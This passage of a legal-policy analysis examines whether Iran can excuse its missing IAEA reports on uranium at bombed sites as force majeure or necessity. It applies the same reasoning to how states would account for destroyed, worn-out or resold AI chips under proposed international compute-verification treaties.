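Article 68 of the agreement also requires Iran to send a special report "without delay" if unusual circumstances lead it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The same duty applies if a store has changed so much that somebody could remove material without permission. A bombed store could meet both conditions, since uranium may have leaked out and the doors may have been destroyed.

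The words "may have" mean that the duty to report arises while a state is still unsure, so a state that waits until it is certain has misread the article. A state does not have to finish counting before it submits a special report, and the report can be a declaration with a stated gap.

### What the IAEA knew, and what it lost

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report from February of that year, gives its estimate of Iran's enriched uranium on the day the bombing began:

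| Material on 13 June 2025 | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20 per cent | 184.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60 per cent | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The percentages give the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need less than 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The 440.9 kilograms contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

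IAEA inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the agency had estimated the other eight from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. It therefore had a good starting figure, unlike the inspectors who tried to work out how much anthrax Iraq had made.

After the attacks, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where the declared material was. While that record is intact, an inspector who finds a numbered seal unbroken on a cylinder can usually rely on the last measurement. Without it, inspectors have to find each cylinder again, check its seal, and weigh and sample the contents if there is any doubt. They may never be able to account fully for the contents of a crushed cylinder, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air and the products scatter.

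The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 it had not checked the bombed sites for seventeen months, and it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived the first strikes.

Some of this uncertainty predates the attacks. Inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the IAEA could not have given a current count of Iran's centrifuges even without the attacks.

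### From the first attacks to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over older, undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. The United States struck three facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety.

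On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, answered that the law might create duties inside Iran but "cannot do so for the IAEA", according to Iran International. He was right, because a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. Grossi asked for a special report on the enriched uranium and offered to adapt inspections to Iran's security concerns.

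Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo on 9 September. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran agreed to report on the bombed facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time". The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that United Nations sanctions returned on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and that Iran said it would suspend the agreement. Inspectors still visited several undamaged facilities that autumn. On 11 November Iran told the IAEA that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council.

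Nine days later the Board called on Iran to give an account of its uranium "without delay". The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

The IAEA asked again on 29 January 2026. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". He added that Iran had not responded to his offer to discuss how to report on the bombed sites and give access to them.

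On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA again stopped inspecting. It returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because China and Russia opposed the decision and can veto any resolution.

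In November Iran wrote that it could not discuss a return to monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026). Grossi encouraged "technical and gradual measures". The two sides seem to have made no further progress by early December. On 4 December, the latest statement on the nuclear programme listed by Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) was its ambassador's speech to the Board on 18 November.

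### Iran's case

Iran warned in 2025 that its attackers might return, and they did. *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a paper Iran wrote for other governments, complains that some Western states dismissed the warning as a pretext. It counts at least 17 waves of attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. It also quotes the American president as saying of Iran's nuclear material in June 2026, "we'll take it out and destroy it".

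Iranian officials also argue that the safeguards agreement is unsuited to wartime. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agreement's drafters had normal, peaceful conditions in mind, according to The Media Line's *Iran Says IAEA Safeguards Not Built for Wartime After Strikes on Nuclear*. Mohammad Eslami, who heads the organisation, asked the IAEA to set procedures for bombed sites. The request is reasonable, because inspectors at an ordinary plant compare a list with the cylinders on the floor, but they have no standard method for checking a collapsed tunnel that may contain toxic gas and unexploded bombs.

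Iran also fears that the information it reports will guide the next strike. In April 2026 Araghchi warned that data disclosed by the IAEA's chief could fuel attacks, according to Iran Daily's *FM warns UN of catastrophic risk from strikes on peaceful nuclear sites*. In November Iran brought up the confidentiality of its data again, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

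The November 2025 resolution makes this fear more credible. It asked Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium to both the Board and the Security Council. The United States, which had bombed the sites, sits on both. Marking a report confidential also gives it little protection, since Reuters and the Associated Press both described the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026 on the day it came out.

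Iran's last argument is that the IAEA stopped inspecting first. Grossi himself called the suspension "inevitable" when he presented the Cairo agreement (IAEA (2025)).

### The IAEA's reply

The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), repeats Grossi's position that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". He is right if he means that Iran cannot suspend the agreement by passing a law. Force majeure and necessity would not suspend it either.

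The phrase is too broad if it means that nothing could excuse a missed inspection. The IAEA has acted as if some missed inspections could be excused. It withdrew its staff, acknowledged an "unprecedented situation" and negotiated special procedures. In February 2026 it offered to begin examining the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran rather than at the site.

The withdrawal of inspectors helps Iran to explain why nobody visited the bombed plants, at least while the attacks lasted. It does not explain the missing report, because Iran can report to the IAEA without inspectors in the country. Japan drew this distinction in November 2025, when *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025) acknowledged the difficulties at the bombed facilities but still urged Iran to send the special report without delay.

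### Has Iran pleaded force majeure or necessity?

Iran does not appear to have named either plea in an official letter. Neither term appears in the passages the IAEA quotes from Iran's letters of February 2026, in Iran's paper for other governments, or in its ambassador's speeches to the Board that June and September. A formal plea could still appear in the longer explanatory notes that Iran has circulated to the IAEA's members.

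A state does not have to use particular words to invoke force majeure or necessity, and the letter of 2 February comes close to invoking both. "Materially impracticable" resembles the material impossibility needed for force majeure, and "essential security considerations" resembles the essential interest needed for necessity. But the same failure cannot be both unavoidable, as force majeure requires, and a choice, as necessity assumes, so Iran would have to say which plea applies to each failure.

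"Impracticable" is also the weaker word, because it can describe work that is merely dangerous, slow or expensive, which would not have satisfied the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal. By September Iran had chosen a stronger term. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible". The word "safe" leaves some doubt, because it suggests that people could enter but might be hurt. Distress fits that situation better and could excuse Iran for not sending staff or inspectors into a site under fire.

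Najafi, Iran's ambassador, relied instead on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. Both articles are difficult to apply here. The treaty still has its object, because Iran has undamaged facilities and probably most of its uranium. The bombing has made Iran's duty to account for that uranium harder to carry out, but has not transformed it. The International Court of Justice rejected similar arguments from Hungary in the Danube case.

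In the same speech Najafi said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them. That is hard to reconcile with two articles about ending or suspending a treaty. It is close to a description of force majeure, which would probably be a better excuse for Iran if it could prove that performance was impossible.

### Bombed and undamaged facilities

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, as well as one smaller location in Tehran that was undamaged in 2025. Its excuse is much better for some of them than for others:

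| Facilities | Condition | Access since the first attacks | Could Iran have reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, two plants at Natanz, four at Isfahan | Bombed in June 2025 with nuclear material inside | None | Yes, though perhaps without a full count |
| Khondab reactor | Bombed while unfinished; no nuclear material | None | Yes; it had no uranium to count |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Attacked, according to Iran; exact location unknown to the IAEA | None, before or after | Yes, at least on its location and contents before the attacks |
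| Nine facilities in Tehran, Isfahan and Karaj | Undamaged in June 2025 | At least one visit each by February 2026; no known visit after that | Yes before 28 February 2026; probably yes since |
| Three units at Bushehr | Undamaged in June 2025; a structure about 350 metres from the reactor damaged in 2026 | Several visits, including June and September 2026 | Yes; it updated its design information |
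| Karun power plant | At an early stage of construction; no nuclear material | None | Yes; it had no uranium to count |

Force majeure is most plausible for the seven bombed facilities that held uranium. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, spoke of nuclear material buried under rubble, and nobody can weigh a buried cylinder. But the argument has to be made separately for each tunnel. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles do not prove that anyone had reached the cylinders, since crews might have been sealing the entrance, but the traffic suggests that Iran could find out and report whether the tunnels were open.

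Iran's silence about the new plant at Isfahan is harder to explain. Diplomats believe the plant is inside the tunnel complex, but Iran has not told the IAEA its exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran knows where it built the plant, whatever damage the attacks did. It may fear that answering would reveal whether the plant survived, but that would be a reason to withhold the information, so it would fall under necessity, not force majeure.

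Iran's record at the undamaged sites was fairly good until February 2026. But after the second round of attacks began, it sent the IAEA no information on the status of any facility except Bushehr, at least until early June. That spring the IAEA recorded damage at Natanz, Khondab and Bushehr, but none at the small research reactors in Tehran and Isfahan. War might still have closed offices and scattered staff, and Najafi told the Board that the attackers had killed 17 university scientists. The death of a laboratory's record keeper could excuse a late report, but Iran would have to show this for each laboratory.

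The inspections at Bushehr support both sides of the argument. Iran cites them as proof that it cooperates where it can. But the site had come under attack, so they also show that inspections could resume near recent damage once the two parties agreed.

Iran also kept communicating with the IAEA during the fighting. It told the agency about attacks on Bushehr on 4, 17 and 24 March and on Natanz on 12 and 21 March. If Iran could report a strike within days, it could also report that it had been unable to count the uranium beneath the site.

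### A report with stated gaps

Suppose inspectors last saw twenty cylinders in a tunnel that bombs later damaged. Iranian engineers have since reached twelve, can see five more behind fallen rock and cannot find the other three. Iran could report twelve intact, five seen but not measured and three missing, with the date of the search. If nobody has entered the tunnel since the bombing, Iran could give the earlier count of twenty and say that nobody has been in to check it. It could also say whether anyone moved cylinders before the bombing, since the officials who ordered any move would know without entering the tunnel.

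The report would not restore continuity of knowledge, but it would give inspectors an account to test. The IAEA has said it needs the report to discuss with Iran how to verify the contents. Najafi's remark about rubble is no substitute, because he named no site and gave no quantity.

Iran has failed to declare what happened to this uranium, but the IAEA's reports do not show that it has made a false declaration. In April 2026 Iran's mission to the United Nations claimed in a post on X that all the enriched uranium remained fully under IAEA monitoring, according to ANA's *Iran Says All Enriched Uranium Remains Under IAEA Oversight* (2026). That was untrue, since inspectors had not seen the material at the bombed sites for ten months, but the post was not a report under Article 68. Repeating the claim in a special report would be a false declaration.

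Iran's silence does not prove that it has diverted the uranium. But its argument that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" is weaker now, because inspectors cannot detect a diversion at sites they cannot enter.

A necessity plea could excuse Iran for withholding some details. The danger to its sites is far better documented than the danger Hungary feared on the Danube, and a map of passable tunnels would help an attacker. But the total amount of uranium at each enrichment level would not reveal where it is stored. Iran could have asked to file the locations separately, on condition that Grossi gave the Board and the Security Council only totals. Under the "only way" test, Iran would have to show that such arrangements could not have worked, and it had not answered Grossi's offer to discuss them.

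Other states also have a serious interest in the missing information, because it concerns enough uranium for about ten bombs. Necessity might therefore excuse Iran for withholding coordinates, but probably not for withholding everything.

### Did Iran contribute to the situation?

Iran's critics can point to a long record. It is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA early design information on new facilities and ended the wider access it had allowed under an additional protocol. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first attack. Critics might argue that if Iran had been more open, the attacks might not have happened, and that inspectors would have lost less even if they had.

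Iran answers that the attackers are responsible for the damage. According to Dawn, its deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said nobody can bomb safeguarded facilities and then hold the resulting "ambiguity" against Iran. Iran has support in resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference, under which an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the United Nations Charter.

Iran has the stronger argument about the bombing. Its earlier breaches may have influenced the decision to attack, but it was the attack that buried the cylinders. If those breaches counted as a substantial contribution, a state could bomb another's stores over a reporting dispute and then blame the victim for the missing inventory.

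The argument is weaker for what happened afterwards. Iran passed the law suspending cooperation, let a security council decide whether to cooperate, and ended the Cairo agreement. Najafi blames the Western governments for making that agreement useless by proposing the November resolution. The resolution gave Iran reason for resentment, but it did not prevent Iran from writing a report it had agreed in September to provide.

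The dates also weaken Iran's case. The first attacks ended on 24 June 2025 and the next began on 28 February 2026, 249 days later. The Court held, when Italy blamed a bomb for its missing statistics, that an excuse lasts only as long as a diligent administration needs to overcome the difficulty. Iran might well need more than eight months to clear a tunnel, but it should not need that long to describe the tunnel's condition. The attacks of 2026 may excuse new delays at the sites they affected, but they cannot explain why Iran had not sent the special report before they began.

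## AI chips that are destroyed, worn out or untraceable

When the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites began, the IAEA had a close estimate of how much enriched uranium they held. Inspectors would have no such estimate for AI chips, because no treaty yet requires states to declare them. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would. A state bound by one of them would have a much better excuse for an inaccurate declaration if a missile destroyed its chips than if they wore out or were resold without a record.

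### What the draft agreements would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Each party would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility it had declared to an international technical body.

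A party would file a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement entering into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The party would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the technical body would have to approve. In an emergency, the party could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

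Article V of the draft comes close to a clause on lost chips. A broken or surplus chip still counts as working until the technical body has arranged a certificate of its destruction, and parties may not destroy chips without oversight. This makes sense for a chip that a technician removes from a rack, because somebody might repair it, but it suits a missile strike badly. Nobody can supervise destruction by an enemy, and an incinerated chip may never qualify for a certificate, so the state might have to keep it on the register indefinitely. The article sets no deadline for reporting such a loss and does not specify what evidence the state must produce.

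*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that inspectors follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction, confirming each one's location and owner. The paper also says that inspectors faced with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, then investigate the site or firm in question, then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters, and the other parties could impose a partial penalty. These steps would help inspectors deal with a doubtful claim of loss, but they do not include a way for an honest state to remove a lost chip from the count.

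A third study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), came from a programme at Oxford University. It concluded that states could verify rules on AI computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, including these three, and found that seven had a registry of chip locations.

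In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners register their chips with a central regulator and every sale requires a new entry. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would begin a "Secure Chips Agreement" with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips. An earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination sites, or briefly in transit between them. Its inspectors would look for "many" chips in undeclared places, so they would not be looking for a few dozen that a state had mislaid, even though the state would have broken its duty to report them.

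### Strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

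Late the next day, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and that another had landed near the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply. These reports give no figure for AI chips destroyed, and there may have been few or none, since a power cut can take a data centre offline without destroying any chips. A state therefore cannot count every chip at a site as destroyed merely because a drone hit the site.

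Amazon's quick statement also suggests that a state could report such a loss promptly. If a treaty had required the Emirates to declare the chips at those sites, the government could have named the buildings and the date of the attack within two days, even if it needed months to assess the damage.

After these attacks and the later strike on a Yandex data centre in Russia, a state would find it hard to call the next one unforeseen. The draft treaties may also increase the loss from each strike. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in a limited number of facilities, which would be easier for inspectors to watch but also easier for an enemy to hit.

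### Worn-out chips

Chips fail, and owners retire working chips when newer ones do the same job more cheaply. Scher and colleagues put the lifecycle of an AI chip at "typically only a few years". If the average is four years, a state with a steady stock of 1,000,000 chips retires about 250,000 a year, or roughly 62,000 in each 90-day reporting period. A fast-growing stock would lose a smaller share because fewer of its chips are old. An average life of six years would cut the annual figure to about 167,000, so negotiators would need measured rates for each model.

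A state could not call wear unforeseen, because anyone who buys chips expects to replace them, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows for replacements in its discussion of production limits. Wear also does not make a declaration impossible, because a worn-out chip is still in its rack and still carries its serial number.

The record usually becomes inaccurate later, when a technician throws the chip away, sells it for parts or sends it for repair. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that governments can certify the chips' destruction and nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored building. In the example above, inspectors would then have nearly 700 chips to certify every day, so they would probably have to work in sealed batches and open only a random few.

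### Smuggled and resold chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it likely that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Chips sold legally are also hard to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

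American prosecutors have described how some chips disappear. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers prosecutions of 14 defendants. In one case, prosecutors say the buyer was a property company that had never completed a deal. In another, Nvidia's markings were allegedly replaced at a Houston warehouse with the label of a brand that did not exist.

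The case most relevant to a treaty involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In August 2025 its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, the real servers would have held almost 17,000 chips. According to the indictment, a recording from December 2025 shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, swapping stickers that carried serial numbers on the eve of a government inspection. He and several other people did this with the help of a hair dryer. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

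Companies can also transfer chips several times without disguising them. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If a lease changes only who uses a chip, a register of owners and locations remains correct, but a sale can make both entries wrong on the same day.

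### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows checking by inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

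In mid-November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes a good practical objection to the "periodic" inspections the bill permits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as in the hair dryer example.

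In the signal method, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is on the right continent, but not which building it is in. Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack tracking firmware and that owners could refuse to install it.

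Signalling a chip to see whether it responds is of limited use for proving a loss, because neither a burned chip nor one switched off and stored in a warehouse will respond. But if a chip that a state reported as destroyed in March responds in June, the March report was wrong.

### An invented example with 90,000 missing chips

In this invented example, a treaty requires declarations every 31 March, and a state's register lists 1,000,000 AI chips. On 2 March a missile destroys a data centre listed as holding 60,000 of them. While preparing the declaration, officials discover that private firms have resold 30,000 other chips, which neither the firms nor the police can find. Staff confirm the remaining 910,000.

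A false declaration would give 1,000,000 chips as the complete figure. A declaration with a stated gap would list 910,000 confirmed, 60,000 last counted at the bombed site and 30,000 resold to buyers the state cannot trace. The three pleas would probably have these results:

| Plea and type of declaration | 60,000 chips at the bombed site | 30,000 resold chips |
|---|---|---|
| Force majeure, stated gap | Succeeds until a diligent administration could have searched the site | Fails |
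| Force majeure, false declaration | Fails, because officials knew of the strike | Fails, unless fraud defeated every ordinary check |
| Distress, stated gap | Succeeds while a search would endanger lives | Does not apply |
| Distress, false declaration | Fails | Does not apply |
| Necessity, stated gap | Might excuse withholding the new location of surviving chips | Might excuse withholding a suspect's name, but not the number |
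| Necessity, false declaration | Very unlikely to succeed | Fails |

The state has a good case for force majeure at the bombed site. It could not have stopped the missile, and its staff cannot count chips under a collapsed roof. But the plea covers only what the strike made impossible. The manufacturer still has the serial numbers, and the state can report what its search teams find each week. The state could also lose the plea if it had housed an army command post in the same building. A plea of distress would help slightly if unexploded munitions or damaged batteries made the ruins dangerous to search.

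The state might plead necessity if it moved the surviving chips and refused to say where, for fear of a second strike. The emergency rule in Scher and colleagues' draft would weaken that plea, because it already lets a party move chips first and report afterwards. But the party must inform the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If one of them had fired the missile, the state would have a much better argument for telling only the technical body.

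The state also has a motive to exaggerate its losses. If 20,000 of the chips survived, declaring all 60,000 destroyed might persuade the attacker not to return. But here too the state could have told inspectors the truth in confidence.

### Why the resales are hard to excuse

The 30,000 resold chips fail the test for force majeure because the state could have foreseen and resisted the trade. Governments have known about chip smuggling for years. In November 2026 the United States announced that it would require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that American officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) describes a letter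 in which 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after it received evidence of diversion. A state that signed a chip treaty after these events could not claim that untraceable resales were unforeseen.

Even if private firms sold the chips, the state made the promise to declare them, and private ownership does not by itself put a chip beyond the state's control. The state can require owners to report their holdings, obtain sales records from distributors, question data-centre technicians and send in the police. Scher and colleagues list all of these powers, and their draft leaves chips in private ownership. They also note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

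At the 2025 price, 30,000 H100s would have cost more than $900 million, and a tax authority should notice a trade that large. But old chips would sell for less, and a dealer could split them into small lots. If each buyer took 16 chips, there would be 1,875 buyers, and the draft would not require any of them to keep the chips in a declared facility. The state would still have to give notice of the transfers, so the sales could put it in breach of that duty as well as the duty to keep an accurate register.

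A state that checked carefully and was deceived deserves more sympathy. If a firm showed the state's inspectors convincing dummies, officials might declare 1,000,000 chips in good faith. Like a ministry whose register an intruder had secretly altered, they would have to show that an ordinary check could not have exposed the fraud. One ordinary check, switching on a few randomly chosen servers, would have exposed dummies that did not work.

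The treaty's wording could also help a state that cannot account for some chips. Scher and colleagues' draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips outside the declared clusters, so a state that made such efforts would not breach that duty even if some chips disappeared. But the draft also requires an accurate register of the clusters, with no exception for a state that tried and failed to keep one.

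A small country's government has less control where one foreign company runs the only large data centre, because it may depend on that company for every serial number. The government can still make reporting a condition of the operating licence, and it cannot use its own commercial secrecy law as an excuse for omitting the figures.

Although there is no good excuse for the resales, the state gains by disclosing them. If it reports the firms' names, sale dates and serial numbers, other parties can search their own registers. Some of the 30,000 chips may turn up as legal imports in a neighbouring country, which would shrink the gap. A false declaration prevents that search, and other parties may then learn of the problem only when a chip appears where it should not be.

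### Chips sold before the treaty or lost with territory

Suppose instead that the firms sold the 30,000 chips years before the treaty, when no law required anyone to record the buyer. The state broke no duty by not tracking them, and it would be harsh to call it negligent. Baker and colleagues accept that existing chips would be a challenge, but they think inspectors could perhaps establish the owners and locations of many of them in retrospect.

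Force majeure fits poorly when a state cannot trace older chips because they were sold without a record of the buyers. An ordinary sale is not an irresistible force, and the state knew when it signed the treaty that it had no such record. The other parties might also argue that it had accepted the risk. A better solution is to address the problem in the treaty, for example by requiring each state to declare the older chips it can identify after reasonable inquiry and to estimate how many others there are.

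If the treaty has no such rule, the state should disclose the gap in its first declaration, when most other parties will have similar gaps. If it first mentions 30,000 untraceable chips five years later, the other parties will suspect that it diverted them recently.

The state may no longer be responsible for declaring some of those chips. Scher and colleagues' draft covers clusters within a party's jurisdiction, so a chip that a buyer took abroad belongs on another register. But the state needs evidence that the chip left, because otherwise two countries could each say that the other has it.

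A state that has lost territory, as Georgia and Moldova did, has a stronger excuse. If separatists seize a data centre with 30,000 chips, the government cannot send anyone to count them. It can still give the last count, the serial numbers and the date it lost control, so it has no excuse for leaving the site out.

The other parties can check part of that account by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and that satellites reliably detect data centres above that size, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 30,000 would be well above that size, so the parties could see whether the building was still standing and probably whether it was running. They would learn much less if the separatists divided up the chips. A 12-metre shipping container can hold a hundred H100-equivalents with no distinctive equipment outside, so 300 containers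 would hold all 30,000.

### Why a small allowance would not be enough

A treaty can avoid arguments about excuses by letting every state lose a fixed share of its stock. The European treaty on conventional forces did this for accidents, up to 1.5 per cent of a state's ceiling. In the invented example, the same share of 1,000,000 chips would be 15,000, enough to cover a quarter of the chips at the bombed site or half of the resold ones. At least 75,000 of the 90,000 would remain unexplained.

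Raising the allowance would be dangerous because 15,000 chips would be enough for a prohibited training run, whereas the European allowance covered too few tanks to change the balance of power. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which their draft bans training. At the same efficiency, 30,000 H100s would need a little over nine hours, and 15,000 would need less than a day. Large clusters lose some efficiency, but the conclusion would hold even if these times tripled.

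A fixed percentage also treats very different losses the same way. Chips wear out in large, fairly predictable numbers every year, so inspectors can certify these losses in batches. Missile strikes may destroy no chips for a decade and then 60,000 in one night, and the state can show inspectors the ruins. Resold chips probably still exist and work, so there is little reason to take them off the count.

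### Telling a destroyed chip from a hidden one

Suppose the state in the example secretly moved 20,000 chips out of the data centre in February, before the missile hit. It would have the same invoices, list of serial numbers and photographs of a ruined building as an honest state, and its register would show 60,000 chips as destroyed. Assad's government made a similar claim when it blamed an air strike for the loss of two gas cylinders, and inspectors could not check it.

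The manufacturer's records would prove that the chips existed and who first bought them, but not where they were on the night of the strike. A serial number on a sticker proves very little, as the alleged use of the hair dryer suggests. Baker and colleagues recommend identifiers stored inside the chip, which are harder to fake.

Debris is better evidence, as long as inspectors can connect it to the right chips. Suppose a search team recovers 41,000 damaged chips from the ruins. Inspectors choose 500 at random, read the numbers inside them and compare these with the manufacturer's list for the site. If all 500 match, they can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.6 per cent of the recovered chips, or roughly 250, are substitutes. This check works only if the numbers survived the fire, and it does not cover the 19,000 chips that nobody found, which may have burned completely or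 been taken away by lorry in February.

Electricity records may help show whether chips left the site before the strike. Sixty thousand H100s draw about 60 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate. If the site's consumption fell from 60 to 40 megawatts two weeks before the strike, inspectors should ask whether a third of the chips had left. If the state answered that the operator had switched them off for repairs, inspectors could check this with the operator's staff and maintenance records. Satellite pictures of lorries at the loading bay would also help inspectors judge whether chips had been removed.

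Some of the 19,000 chips may still be in doubt, and Scher and colleagues' draft would continue to count them as working chips. That is hard on an honest state, especially if the treaty limits how many chips it may own, because the lost chips would count towards the limit and the state could not replace them. Removing them from the register would be unfair to the other parties if the state was lying. The parties could instead list them separately as unverified losses and keep a running total for each state. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might combine several ambiguous incidents into one serious violation, and a running total would make that easier to notice. A state may lose 19,000 chips in a missile strike through bad luck, but it would struggle to explain a similar loss every year.
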